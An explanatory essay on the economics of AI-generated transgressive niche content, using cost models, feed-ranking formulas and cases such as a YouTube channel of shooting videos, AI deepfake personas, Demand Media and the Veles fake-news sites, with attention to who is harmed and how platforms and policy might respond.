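# How generative AI changes the economics of transgressive niche content

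## What is transgressive niche content, and how does it make money?

Transgressive content is material whose appeal or reach depends on breaking a moral norm, a platform rule or a law. A niche is a group of viewers or buyers who share a narrow taste, identity or interest. Transgressive niche content includes cruelty played for laughs, sexual material for unusual tastes, and mockery of a particular minority. Some of this has always existed, but much of it was too expensive to make for so few people, or too risky or embarrassing to make. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written request) has cut the cost of making nearly all of it, and can also generate people who do not exist. The question is whether that makes it profitable to supply small, harmful niches that human producers did not serve.

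In June 2025 somebody opened a YouTube channel that showed only videos of women being shot. The operator made them with Veo, Google's video generator, and left its watermark in the corner. According to 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot*, the channel had 27 videos, just over 1,000 subscribers and more than 175,000 views. YouTube removed it after 404 Media asked for comment. The operator needed no actress or crew to make videos for an audience that was tiny by YouTube's standards.

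A channel that shows only shootings is transgressive in this sense, but a news report about a shooting is not, because people watch the report for the news. The definition covers reach as well as appeal because some material spreads through people who dislike it but still stop to look and leave angry comments.

Transgressive content overlaps with AI slop, which is mass-produced AI-generated content that takes little effort to make. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) lists slop's typical features as superficial competence, far less effort than the same output would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. Slop can have all three without breaking a norm, and plenty of it is harmless. But viewers do notice the overlap. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, coded 516 Reddit posts and comments about "AI slop" and counted 92 complaints of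 moral transgression, many of them about animals in distress. Only visual flaws such as fused limbs came up more often, at 108. People often discuss slop on Reddit to complain about it, so the count doesn't show how much slop is transgressive.

### Status and victims

How a maker can earn from a piece of content depends largely on its status under the law and platform rules. The mildest class is lawful but off-putting content, which stays online and can make money. For example, YouTube's *Advertiser-friendly content guidelines* allow ads on a scripted fight with barely visible injuries.

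The next category is demonetised material, which may stay online but earns its maker no money from the platform. The trade site Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) lists some of YouTube's examples, including a series that repeatedly puts animals in exaggerated distress and an AI "doctor" who recommends remedies. Other companies base their rules on how the material was made, regardless of what it depicts. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that Medium, Pixiv and Reddit prohibit earning from any AI-generated content.

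The platform bans a third class of content altogether. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes videos of cartoon vegetables torturing and killing one another, which circulate on TikTok even though its rules prohibit extreme violence. Finally, some material is illegal. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and a growing number of countries also outlaw fake sexual images of real adults.

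Which of these classes a video falls into depends on the platform and on enforcement. A video can earn money on one platform and break the rules of another, and a rule has no effect until somebody applies it. The channel of shootings, for example, stayed on YouTube until a reporter wrote to the company.

The same material can also be classified by whom it harms, which is often the viewer, and often a child. In *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*, Gioino (2026) reports that the advocacy group Fairplay and its co-signatories asked YouTube in an open letter to ban AI-generated videos from its children's service. Fairplay's Rachel Franz argues that such videos hijack the attention of children who are only beginning to develop impulse control, and distort their picture of reality. YouTube says it limits AI content in the children's app to a small set of high-quality channels. Adult viewers can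 be harmed too. One Reddit user in Li and Banks's sample described parents who gave up prescribed treatments after watching AI-generated ads.

In other cases, the content harms the group it depicts. 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* traces a network of Instagram accounts whose operators took videos from human creators, altered the faces so that the women seemed to have Down syndrome, and sold the results through subscription sites. Such a video can degrade people with Down syndrome even if none of them appear in it.

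The real people depicted are another set of victims, and they include the creators whose videos the network took. 404 Media's *AI influencers are deepfaking their faces onto real women's bodies* points out that a woman whose face is swapped is still in the video, and that she loses control of both her body and her work. Sometimes the target is famous. The Current's *YouTube's AI slop problem might be too big to stop* (2025) describes a channel of fake beer commercials, one of which ridicules a man who appears to be Elon Musk.

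Whether content is legal or allowed on a platform does not reliably show whether it will harm a viewer. A lawful cartoon may upset a four-year-old who sees it repeatedly, and an adult who seeks out a gory potato video may be unaffected by it, even though TikTok prohibits it.

### Why people left niches unserved

There are at least three possible reasons why nobody makes something that somebody wants, and cheaper production affects some of them more than others.

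Some niche content is never made because it would have too few buyers. Kommers and colleagues argue that people would happily consume a vast range of specialised content, but that for most of it "the audience is too small to justify its production". Economists study this balance between the benefit to consumers and the cost of production as optimum product diversity. When the cost of production drops close to zero, much smaller audiences become worth serving. Kommers and colleagues offer no measurements to support this argument, and most of their examples are benign, such as a conversation with a simulated Power Ranger, but the same reasoning applies to harmful content.

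Shame or legal risk can also deter a producer who has plenty of customers. Drawing on his work designing markets, the economist Roth (2007) found in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* that distaste for a transaction can constrain it as firmly as technology does. Such distaste changes over time. Lending at interest was once widely considered repugnant and no longer is, while indentured servitude has become repugnant. AI reduces the shame a little, since an operator can work alone and never show their face. It does much less to reduce the legal risk, because making an illegal image more cheaply doesn't make it legal.

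In the remaining case, no performer was willing or none could exist. 404 Media's *Two Heads, Three Boobs* describes the Instagram account of "Valeria and Camelia", supposedly 25-year-old conjoined twins from Florida. They are an AI persona, an invented person (here two) shown through AI-generated images, video or text, who posts as if real. The article reports that as the market for nude images of AI personas grew crowded, operators turned to stranger bodies. Besides saving money, the software lets them sell performances that no budget could have bought before. It also removes a safeguard, because real performers can limit what a producer makes by refusing.

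These reasons are hard to tell apart because nobody can count how many people would buy a product that has never been sold. Some niches may be empty simply because nobody wants the content.

### Four sources of income

The most familiar source of income is a share of advertising revenue. The platform sells ads beside the videos and passes on part of the money, usually after the creator meets a threshold. On YouTube, according to The Current, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing over the past year. TikTok's programme, according to Li and Banks, required 100,000 views in the past 30 days as of August 2026. The channel of shootings had passed YouTube's subscriber threshold, but its 175,000 views would have had to average about 82 seconds each to reach 4,000 hours. Since 2021 YouTube has also run ads on channels that do not qualify, so a video can bring in advertising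 money without its maker receiving any. Gioino reports that Fairplay put the annual revenue of the top AI slop channels aimed at children at more than $4.25 million, though Fairplay is a campaigning group and its figure covers only the most successful channels.

With subscriptions, viewers pay directly, usually on a different site from the one where they found the content. Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* found half a dozen AI personas with roughly a million Instagram followers between them. Their operators built the following with fake celebrity photos, and one set showing a persona with the wrestler and actor John Cena drew over 3.2 million likes. All but one of the personas had a profile on Fanvue, a subscription site that permits AI personas, where people pay to see explicit pictures. The operators use Instagram to attract subscribers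 and don't need it to pay them, so cutting off ad money there would change little.

A commission is a payment for one item made to order. Human performers have sold made-to-order work for years. 404 Media's *Aliens and Angel Numbers* mentions custom videos among the things creators sell on the adult platform ManyVids. The buyer may be the only viewer, so earnings from a commission don't depend on view counts.

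Operators can also use an audience to sell courses or goods, including merchandise, health supplements and other people's products. 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry* reviewed more than 1,000 AI-generated Instagram accounts and found operators linking to dating sites and AI apps as well as subscription pages. Courses and guides teach other people to run the same kind of business. They are poor evidence that the business is profitable, because the sellers earn money even if their students don't, and they have an incentive to exaggerate the profits.

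### How a feed ranks posts

Apart from commissions, all of this needs viewers, and on the big platforms most of them arrive through a feed that software puts in order. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes the core of such a system as a weighted sum of predictions. For each post, the software estimates how likely a particular user is to like it, comment on it, share it or linger over it. It multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

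score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The posts with the highest scores appear first. For video, the predictions include how long the user will watch. X, formerly Twitter, still ranks posts this way, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported when the company published new code in January 2026.

A ranking formula that gives replies much more weight than likes can favor disturbing pictures over pleasant ones. In the formula that Twitter released in 2023, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. To illustrate with invented probabilities, a pleasant picture with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32, where a retweet is worth 1. A disturbing picture with a 1% chance of a like and a 4%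 chance of a reply would score 0.005 + 1.08, or about 1.09, more than three times as much. The formula doesn't account for the content of a reply, so "How could anyone post this?" counts as much as "Lovely".

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains that the same 2023 formula also weighted a predicted "not interested" heavily against a post. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, from the newsletter codepointer, finds four negative weights in X's newer code, so a likely block lowers a post's ranking. Shocking content therefore pays only while enough people argue with it instead of blocking its creator.

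The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). It compared the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking chose for each of 806 users with the ten most recent posts from accounts those users followed. The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and users did not prefer the political posts among them. The study covered text on one platform in February 2023, so its findings may not carry over to AI video on TikTok. *Beyond Likes* (2025) notes that this kind of ranking can favour strong positive emotion as well as negative, so a video of a rescued kitten may do as well as one of a kitten in danger. Platforms have made some corrections, such as surveys that ask users whether a post was worth their time (*Bonsai*, 2025).

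Feeds help niche producers by showing their content to strangers. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) showed that Facebook was recommending AI images to people who did not follow the pages that posted them, so an operator does not have to know where an audience is. According to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), operators usually make a great many items and hope that a few spread widely.

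### Costs and revenue

Whether this content is profitable depends on a few quantities. Set-up cost is what an operator spends once, before earning anything, on learning the tools, designing a persona and posting unpaid until the account qualifies for payment. It is the same for any audience size. Cost per item is the fees and time needed to make each additional video or picture. This cost can be very low. Pugnana notes that many video generators offer a limited free version and that one creator can make hundreds of short clips. Revenue per thousand views is what the operator receives after the platform takes its share. Together these determine the break-even audience, the smallest audience whose payments cover the cost of serving it.

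At an illustrative rate of $1 per thousand views, the channel of shootings would have earned $175 in all, or about $6.50 a video. That is too little to hire a cast, though it might pay someone for a few minutes of work at a keyboard. Subscriptions would earn the same per thousand views if one viewer in 10,000 paid $10 for a month. One customer who paid $175 for a commissioned video would have brought in as much as the whole channel.

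## When does cheaper production make a small niche worth supplying?

A producer who has to spend money before the first sale needs a minimum number of customers, however badly they want the product. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) describes Michael Spence's 1976 model, in which a product appears only if a firm can cover both the set-up cost and the cost of each unit. Whether it can depends partly on whether it can charge different buyers different prices, and partly on how many customers it loses to similar products.

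Dixit and Stiglitz (1977), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, compared what a market supplies with what would serve consumers best. By their test, a product is worth making if its revenue plus its consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they actually pay) covers its cost. Suppose a film costs $1,000 to make, 50 people would pay up to $15 for it and another 50 would pay up to $8. The film is worth $1,150 to its audience, but it would bring in only $750 at a single price of $15 or $800 at $8, so nobody makes it. A producer who could charge each viewer their maximum would collect $1,150 and make the film. Commissions come close to this because the seller quotes each buyer a separate price.

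Their general results are more favorable than this example. In their central case, the market offers as much variety as it can without subsidies. When products differ in cost and demand, though, the market tends to neglect the ones that a few people want intensely. In their example, opera loses out to football because opera lovers would pay far more than the ticket price, but the opera house can't collect the difference. The same is probably true of content for a rare sexual taste.

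Waldfogel studied 246 American radio markets. A radio station costs the same to run however many listeners it has, and its signal covers a limited area. The number of stations aimed at Black listeners rose with the local Black population, but a larger white population did not increase it and may have reduced it. Black listeners in mostly white cities therefore had fewer stations aimed at them. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, later estimated that the mix of stations implied weighting white listeners' welfare two to three times as heavily as Black listeners'.

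Waldfogel also gives a toy example of a town where five people will eat only apples, five will eat only bananas, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples. If a seller needs ten customers to stay in business, the town gets one banana seller and the apple eaters go without. If a seller needs only one customer, the town gets ten banana sellers and five apple sellers. Lower set-up costs reduce the number of customers a seller needs, so the minority gets served. Most of this literature concerns minorities who deserve better service, such as people with rare diseases that drug companies ignore, but the same arithmetic applies to people who want videos of women being shot.

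### The long tail

Online retail is an earlier case of technology changing which small niches were worth supplying. *The Long Tail*, a 2004 Wired article by the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson, explained that shops and cinemas needed enough customers nearby to justify carrying a title. An average cinema needed about 1,500 people over a two-week run, and an average record shop needed to sell two copies of a CD a year. *Lagaan*, the top-rated Hindi film on the Internet Movie Database, opened on two American screens, although about 1.7 million Indians lived in the United States. "An audience too thinly spread is the same as no audience at all," Anderson wrote. Online shops could reach such audiences wherever they lived, and Anderson expected the shops to earn a great deal from obscure titles.

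Online shops made the film *Lagaan* cheaper to distribute, but someone had already paid to make it. Generative AI reduces the cost of production, so it could extend the long tail to works that nobody has made.

Sales and listening data give reason to doubt that producers can earn a living from the long tail. Elberse (2008), in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*, examined three months of listening by more than 60,000 subscribers to the music service Rhapsody. The most popular 10% of tracks took 78% of the plays. The other 940,000 or so tracks shared about 7 million plays, an average of between seven and eight each. At $1 per thousand plays, a track with that average would earn less than a cent. Elberse also found that in American home video, the number of titles selling only a few copies a week almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, while the number selling none quadrupled.

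Marginal Revolution's *Has “The Long Tail” been refuted?* (2008) counters, with Anderson's support, that percentages mislead when the catalogue is growing. Elberse partly concedes this, noting that 1% of Rhapsody's catalogue was about 10,000 tracks, as much music as a typical Wal-Mart stocked. Many "hits" by this measure would have counted as niche products in a shop.

Elberse's findings about customers may matter more to an operator thinking of serving a small niche. People who rented the most obscure films from Quickflix, an Australian DVD service, were mostly heavy users. They rented about 50 films in six months, compared with 20 for people who rented popular ones, but more than a third of their rentals still came from the most popular tenth of the catalogue and only 8% from the most obscure tenth. Elberse concludes that there is no separate group with a taste for obscurity. If transgressive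 niches work the same way, much of their audience will be people who watch a lot of everything, and few of them will pay for a subscription. But DVDs may be a poor guide, because someone with an unusual fetish often can't settle for something popular the way a person choosing a film for Saturday night can.

### A condition for entry

Whether an operator should enter a niche comes down to whether the account earns more over its life than it costs:

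L × (V × r/1000 + S × p) > F + D + L × C

The symbols stand for these quantities:

- L is the account lifetime, in months.
- V is the number of views a month, and r is the revenue per thousand views.
- S is the number of subscribers, and p is what the operator keeps from each of them a month.
- F is the set-up cost.
- D is the discovery cost, meaning what it takes to be found by an audience and to qualify for payment.
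- C is the cost of production each month.

If a platform has the same chance h of removing the account every month, the account lasts 1/h months on average. That is ten months if the chance is 10% and two months if it is 50%. The condition assumes that monthly views stay constant and that the operator cares only about the average result.

The best public figures for these quantities come from an operator whose content is mostly harmless. Adavia Davis runs a network of YouTube channels, profiled in Fortune (Roytburg, 2025). The most lucrative channel shows six-hour history documentaries for people to fall asleep to. Software built by Davis's business partner automates nearly every step of production, and a finished video can cost as little as $60. Davis reports about 2 million views a day across the network and revenue of $40,000 to $60,000 a month. Operating costs are about $6,500 a month,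 mostly for small salaried teams. These figures call for caution because Davis also sells an online course, but Fortune reviewed screenshots of the channels' dashboards and recent payment records.

Two million views a day is about 60 million a month, so the network earns roughly $0.67 to $1.00 per thousand views. At those rates, a $60 video breaks even at 60,000 to 90,000 views. If the same video cost $3,000 to make with a human writer, narrator and editor, it would need 3 million to 4.5 million views.

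Subscriptions change the audience size an operator needs a good deal. Suppose an operator charges subscribers $10 a month, keeps $8, and has to make one video a month to stop them cancelling. The table compares the audience this operator needs with the audience an ad-funded video needs.

| Cost of the video | Views needed at $0.67–1.00 per thousand | Subscribers needed at $8 a month |
|---|---|---|
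| $3,000 | 3–4.5 million | 375 |
| $60 | 60,000–90,000 | 8 |
| $1 | 1,000–1,500 | 1 |

An operator who needs only eight subscribers still has to find them. If one viewer in 10,000 subscribes, that takes 80,000 viewers, which is no easier than relying on ads. If one in 1,000 subscribes, it takes 8,000. Subscribers who stay for a second month pay again without the operator having to find anyone new. So a narrow niche suits subscriptions best when its members are unusually keen and can't find similar content elsewhere.

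The channel of shooting videos averaged about 6,500 views a video, roughly a tenth of what a $60 video needs to break even at the higher advertising rate. Davis's rates are probably too high for such a channel, since advertisers prefer calm documentaries to footage of shootings.

### What remains when production is nearly free

Subtracting production costs from both sides of the condition gives the lifetime an account needs:

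L > (F + D) / (V × r/1000 + S × p − C)

A hypothetical account with 200,000 views a month at $1 per thousand and no subscribers earns $200 a month. Setting it up costs $300 and getting it discovered costs $500. If production costs $3,000 a month, the account loses money every month. If production costs $60 a month, the account clears $140 a month and recovers the initial $800 in a little under six months. If production is free, it recovers the $800 in four months.

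Cutting production costs from $3,000 to $60 makes it possible for the account to recover its initial costs, while cutting them from $60 to nothing shortens the recovery time by less than two months. Doubling the discovery cost to $1,000 more than cancels that last gain, since recovery then takes six and a half months even with free production. The risk of removal matters just as much. With free production and the original $800 to recover, a 10% monthly chance of removal leaves an average profit of $1,200, and a 50% chance leaves an average loss of $400.

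Operators can respond by running many accounts. They can reuse their knowledge of the tools and the persona they designed, so with N accounts the set-up cost per account falls from F to F/N. With ten accounts, $300 becomes $30 each. The discovery cost, D, doesn't shrink in the same way, because a new account usually has to find viewers and meet any payment threshold from scratch. The operator's main loss from a ban is therefore having to pay D again. The loss is smaller if the subscribers are on another site, where they can keep paying after the account that attracted them is gone.

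Discovery may also get more expensive as production gets cheaper, because everyone else's production gets cheaper too. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, build this into a model of a content market. They subtract a search cost from every consumer's satisfaction, and that cost grows with the volume of AI content:

search cost = β × ln(1 + η × volume of AI content)

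Here β is how much clutter bothers people, and η sets the scale. Because of the logarithm, the thousandth item adds less clutter than the tenth, but once the volume is large, each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The formula shows why an operator can't treat C and D as independent. However, Zhang and Zhang assume it and explore its effects with simulated creators and consumers, so it doesn't measure how much clutter hinders search on YouTube.

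Account lifetime, L, depends on how hard a platform tries to catch rule-breakers. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that requires creators to label AI content and punishes those it catches hiding it. In the model, strict enforcement is best for the platform when AI content is poor. As the content improves, the platform does better by screening only some of it, and eventually by not enforcing the rule at all, because labels put viewers off and the platform takes a share of what the content earns. If this is right, L could get longer as AI improves. But the model only covers undisclosed AI use, and platforms also have reason to remove videos that frighten advertisers or break the law.

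### The price of shame

People usually want extra pay for work that is humiliating, dangerous or likely to harm their reputation for years, so transgressive content carries a production cost that a history documentary avoids. Economists call this extra pay a compensating differential. It is part of C, and AI removes the part paid to performers.

Suppose a performer would charge $500 to appear in a cookery video and $3,000 to be degraded on camera, and AI can produce either video for $60. The cookery video becomes about eight times cheaper and the degrading one 50 times cheaper. If videos earn $1 per thousand views, the cookery video used to need 500,000 views to cover its cost and the degrading one 3 million. Both now need 60,000. These prices are invented, but wherever performers charged more for transgression, AI reduces the cost of transgressive content by a larger proportion than the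 cost of ordinary content. Where every performer refused, the content effectively couldn't be made at any price before AI.

This argument is separate from the one about small audiences. A degrading video might always have had many potential viewers, but still not enough to cover the pay the performers wanted.

The operator also needs to be paid enough to accept the legal risk. A 1% monthly chance of a $10,000 fine costs $100 a month on average, which is more than the $60 video. For illegal material, that expected penalty can easily be the largest part of C. Some people would not accept even a small chance of prison for any amount a niche account could earn.

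### Why profits don't last

An operator who finds a profitable niche will attract imitators. In Dixit and Stiglitz's model, firms keep entering until the next one would make a loss, so if all firms are alike, none earns more than its costs. Davis, for example, posted a promotional video that showed how the sleep documentaries were made. Within days, Davis told Roytburg, scores of copycats were posting similar videos in a niche that had been Davis's alone.

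The invented account from earlier had $800 of set-up and discovery costs, or $80 a month over its ten-month life. With another $60 a month for production, each operator needs $140 a month to break even. A niche with a million views a month brings in $1,000 at $1 per thousand views. Before AI, when production cost $3,000 a month, that would have supported nobody. It can now support seven operators, but each takes in about $143 a month and keeps only about $3. With an eighth, each would take in $125 and lose money.

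Mankiw and Whinston, in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, add that much of this entry can be wasteful. If a new firm takes its customers from existing firms, its revenue overstates the value it adds for everyone else. Viewers may be hardly happier with seven nearly identical channels than with two. Similar crowding has already appeared in self-published fiction. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of titles selling grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold.

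The eighth operator would earn more in a smaller niche with no competitors. A niche with 200,000 views a month would bring in $200 and leave a profit of $60, about twenty times what each of the seven is making. Davis describes a similar search for small advantages within formats that already work. A recent experiment replaced the usual Reddit stories read over Minecraft footage with horror stories, for people who like to fall asleep to them.

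The same reasoning applies to harmless niches, so an operator could move from Roman history to the history of canals. But shame and the risk of losing an account keep some competitors out of transgressive niches, which makes those niches more likely to be empty. That risk also limits how long the operator can expect to stay. Even if production is free, some niches are too small to supply. The hypothetical account needs $80 a month, which takes at least 80,000 monthly views if ads are its only income. If accounts last only two months, the minimum rises to 400,000 monthly views.

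Davis worries more about large media companies, and expects individual creators to be able to make meaningful money from long AI videos on YouTube only until about 2027. Roytburg describes a Second World War history channel that posted every other day until a media company noticed the niche and began posting three times a day. Davis estimates that such videos cost about $110 each, so matching the company would cost more than $300 a day. A company with a reputation to protect is much less likely to follow an individual creator into making videos of cruelty, which gives individuals another reason to make them.

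### Demand, and harm that nobody pays for

Kommers and colleagues would see much of this as good news, because it meets demand that human producers left unmet. They ask why slop keeps spreading if it has so little value. They also point out that critics have been wrong about kitsch before. Clement Greenberg singled out Norman Rockwell as an example of it, and Rockwell now has a museum. They concede that the same economics has "potentially more insidious" uses, such as propaganda for dictators, but they don't try to say when the harm would outweigh the benefit.

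The spread of slop shows that producers expect to gain from it. This is evidence of social value only if nobody outside the transaction is badly hurt. In their first paragraph, Dixit and Stiglitz name "external effects" as a separate reason why markets fail and set them aside. Anyone who uses their theory to defend harmful content has to subtract the harm from the benefits before comparing them with the costs.

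An example from Kommers and colleagues shows how much personalisation can matter. They observe that videos of people dancing in their underwear have long been easy to find, but that the value of such a video changes when it stars a member of your family. That person may never have agreed to appear in it.

Suppose ten people each pay a seller $8 for a fake sexual video of a woman they know, and each would have paid $12. The video costs $5 to make, so the seller earns a $75 profit and the buyers get $40 of consumer surplus. By Dixit and Stiglitz's test, the video is well worth producing. But if the woman would have refused any offer below $5,000 to allow it, the video does far more harm than good, and the seller still makes it. A producer who needed her cooperation would have had to pay her at least $5,000, but AI lets the seller make the video without her, so she bears that loss uncompensated.

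When the performer is entirely invented, there is nobody to compensate, so the saving is real unless the video degrades a group or harms its viewers. AI could even reduce harm if viewers watched synthetic material instead of material that hurt real performers, but the theory can't predict whether they would switch or watch both.

Advertising further weakens the argument from unmet demand. Paying for a film is decent evidence that someone wanted it. A view on an ad-funded platform is much weaker evidence, because the viewer pays nothing and may have been tricked. Davis has flashed a spider on screen for a split second so that people would rewind to check what they had seen, and has misspelled words so that they would stop to correct them. "I do everything in my power to trick watch time," Davis told Roytburg. Those views still count towards V in the entry condition. Unmet demand therefore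 explains subscriptions and commissions better than it explains disturbing ad-funded videos that viewers wish they hadn't seen.

Cheaper production also creates clutter, because operators pay to make their videos but don't bear the burden on everyone who has to search past them. In Zhang and Zhang's 2026 model, if people mind clutter enough, cheaper AI production makes society worse off even though prices fall. They propose a tax on the volume of AI output. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025), which presents an earlier model, also attributes part of the problem to the platform governing its market badly. A tax on volume would raise C for everybody, which makes sense if the problem is too many videos. It is poorly suited to protecting the woman in the fake video, since one video is enough to hurt her and would be taxed the same as a harmless one.

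### What the theory predicts

If production cost was the main barrier, AI should have its largest effect on material that used to need willing performers or expensive animation. Text and crude cartoons were already cheap, so content farms should have been making disturbing versions of them before generative AI, wherever that was profitable. If producers ignored a cheap format for years, that would suggest the barrier was something else, perhaps the law or a lack of interest.

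How operators earn money should also affect how narrow their content is. Those funded by ads need tens of thousands of views to cover the cost of a $60 video, so they are likely to aim at broad audiences and use shock to reach them. Very small niches should depend on subscriptions and commissions. Many tiny, long-lived channels funded only by ads would count against the theory, unless their videos cost almost nothing to make or their owners ran them for fun.

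If anyone can enter the market, a new technique will be most profitable before it becomes widely known. After that, the number of accounts should grow faster than their total revenue, and operators should move towards stranger material. It would count against this explanation if most operators kept earning high profits in a crowded niche for years.

Now that production is cheap, making AI tools somewhat more expensive should reduce supply only slightly. Removing accounts sooner or making it harder to qualify for payment should reduce it much more. Withdrawing ad money should drive out operators who depend on it. Those who sell subscriptions elsewhere would probably continue much as before, unless they lose the accounts that bring in customers or their means of collecting payment.

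## What did people already supply before generative AI?

One way to test whether production cost was the main barrier to transgressive niche content is to look at what content farms made before generative AI. These businesses produce large volumes of cheap material chosen to attract search or feed traffic. They could get text for a few dollars an article, and by the mid-2010s crude animation was fairly cheap too.

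### Demand Media

Demand Media started in California in 2006, and its best-known site was eHow, a library of instructions for everyday tasks. Wired writer Daniel Roth described to WNYC Studios how the company produced one article. Software detected that people were searching for "cake" together with "butterfly", that advertisers paid well to appear beside those words, and that few web pages covered the subject. A second program collected longer searches containing both words. One freelancer earned 8 cents for turning them into a headline, and another earned 8 cents for improving it to "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A writer then got $15 for the article and a copy editor got $2.50, bringing the total to $17.66.

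Editors used to choose the company's topics. Daniel Roth said that when software chose them instead, the titles were worth five times as much.

The software estimated how much advertising revenue a title would bring in over several years. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* gives the example of an article on planting tomatoes. Demand Media commissioned an article only if the forecast return was high enough. It used the internal rate of return, which Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2011 defines as the discount rate at which later revenue is worth exactly the initial cost:

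cost = R₁/(1 + i) + R₂/(1 + i)² + R₃/(1 + i)³ + …

R₁ and R₂ are the article's earnings, after running costs, in its first and second years, and i is the rate of return. An article that cost $17.66 and earned $10 a year for three years would return about 32% a year. If it earned the whole $30 in the first year, it would return 70%. According to *Demand Media* (2010), a Managing Greatness blog post about the company's stock market filing, eHow articles from the third quarter of 2008 had returned 58% a year by June 2010.

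In 2011 the company took in $15.14 per thousand page views on its own sites. At that rate, a $17.66 article covers its direct cost after about 1,170 views, which can take years. A $60 video on Adavia Davis's YouTube network needs at least 60,000 views to cover its cost. So more than a decade ago, a company that relied on human labour could already afford to write about cake decorations for an audience of about a thousand people.

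Advertisers pay more for some readers than for others. According to the journalism magazine CJR, Demand Media and its competitors looked for topics that readers wanted, that advertisers would pay for, and that somebody could cover at a profit. Daniel Roth pointed out that even ordinary political news failed the advertising test. Somebody reading about Georgia's country roads might need new tires, but a reader of hard news isn't about to buy anything in particular. A reader looking for stories of cruelty is worth even less to a tire company, which also wouldn't want its ads next to such stories.

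Each article covered a narrow topic, but total demand for the library was large, and Demand Media had measured it in advance. CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* reports that the company published an average of more than 5,700 articles and videos a day in the second quarter of 2010. By the start of 2012, its site eHow had over 3 million articles and 160,000 videos. eHow brought in about 31% of the company's $325 million revenue in 2011, or roughly $32 per item that year.

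Even so, Demand Media was losing money before Google acted against it. Fortune (2010) found losses of $22 million in 2009 and $6 million in the first half of 2010, even though the company spread the cost of its content over five years. The internal rate of return includes the cost of making an article but leaves out most of the spending on salespeople, programmers and managers. Those departments cost about $88 million in 2010 across the whole company, which also sold internet domain names, and making articles cheaply did not reduce that cost.

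Google's Panda update, in early 2011, pushed repetitive and low-quality sites down the search results. eHow got more than half of its page views from Google searches, and it often had several articles on the same question, such as how to spot a fake Rolex. The Los Angeles Times reports that monthly visitors fell from 75.5 million in January to just under 57 million in July. eHow's owner, Demand Media, lost $6.4 million in the last quarter of 2011, after a $1 million profit in the same quarter a year earlier. The company halved its spending on cheap how-to articles and deleted thousands of redundant ones. *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (Mangalindan, 2011) contrasts analysts who were encouraged by the new plan with freelancers who were unhappy with it.

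Demand Media declined over several years after Panda, although the update is often remembered as the company's end. Revenue rose by 28% in 2011, while the net loss grew from $5.3 million to $18.5 million. eHow kept losing readers, falling from a peak of 70.5 million American visitors to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Demand Media (2015) reported that visits to its content fell by only 1% in 2014, but that revenue per thousand visits fell by 29%, from $48.39 to $34.22. The company attributed this to weaker pay-per-click advertising and its own decision to sell fewer display ads. It lost $267 million that year, mostly because it wrote off $232 million of goodwill.

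### Veles

The operators in Veles, a town of about 45,000 people in what is now North Macedonia, had much lower overheads. During the 2016 American election they ran websites full of false or misleading political stories, shared the links on Facebook, and earned money when visitors clicked on ads. The Week's *A lot of your fake Donald Trump news is coming from millennials* counts at least 140 such sites.

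The stories cost almost nothing to make because most operators copied them. In OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), Trajche Arsov, the lawyer who started the first American politics site in Veles, says that nobody else in the town wrote original articles. Arsov hired American and British writers, one of whom produced at least 670 pieces. Local labour was cheaper than that. Oman Observer's *How a Macedonian town became a ‘fake news’ hub* quotes a 20-year-old who made about €200 a month from the sites. If that paid for five stories every working day, each cost less than €2.

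Getting the stories in front of Americans cost more. In *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, Hughes and Waismel-Manor report on nine interviews from 2018 and on an online version of the marketing course that many operators had taken. One young woman was saving up €500 for the course, about a month and a half's pay at the average local wage of $380 a month. The teacher, Mirko Ceselkoski, advised students to build up a Facebook page for months before relying on it, to spend up to $10 a day on testing ads, and to subscribe to a $99-a-month service that tracks popular posts. A student who followed all this advice could spend $400 a month on finding an audience and nothing on writing. Discovery was therefore already the main cost for these operators in 2016, as the entry condition predicts for AI video today.

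Estimates of their income vary widely. The three operators whom Hughes and Waismel-Manor interviewed made about €1,000 a month, roughly three times the local wage, on top of other income. NBC Bay Area quotes an operator called Dimitri who claimed to have made at least $60,000 in six months. Locals said six people had each made more than $1 million in 2016, but that is hearsay. Reporters looked for people who had got rich, so €1,000 a month is probably closer to typical, even though it comes from only three people.

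That sum also helps explain why the sites were in Veles. Hughes and Waismel-Manor argue that an extra $300 a month might not tempt an American into a shady business but could support a family in Veles, where one resident told them, "We can't afford anything." The extra pay people want for disreputable work depends on their other options, so producers could reduce it by moving to a poorer town long before they could do so with software.

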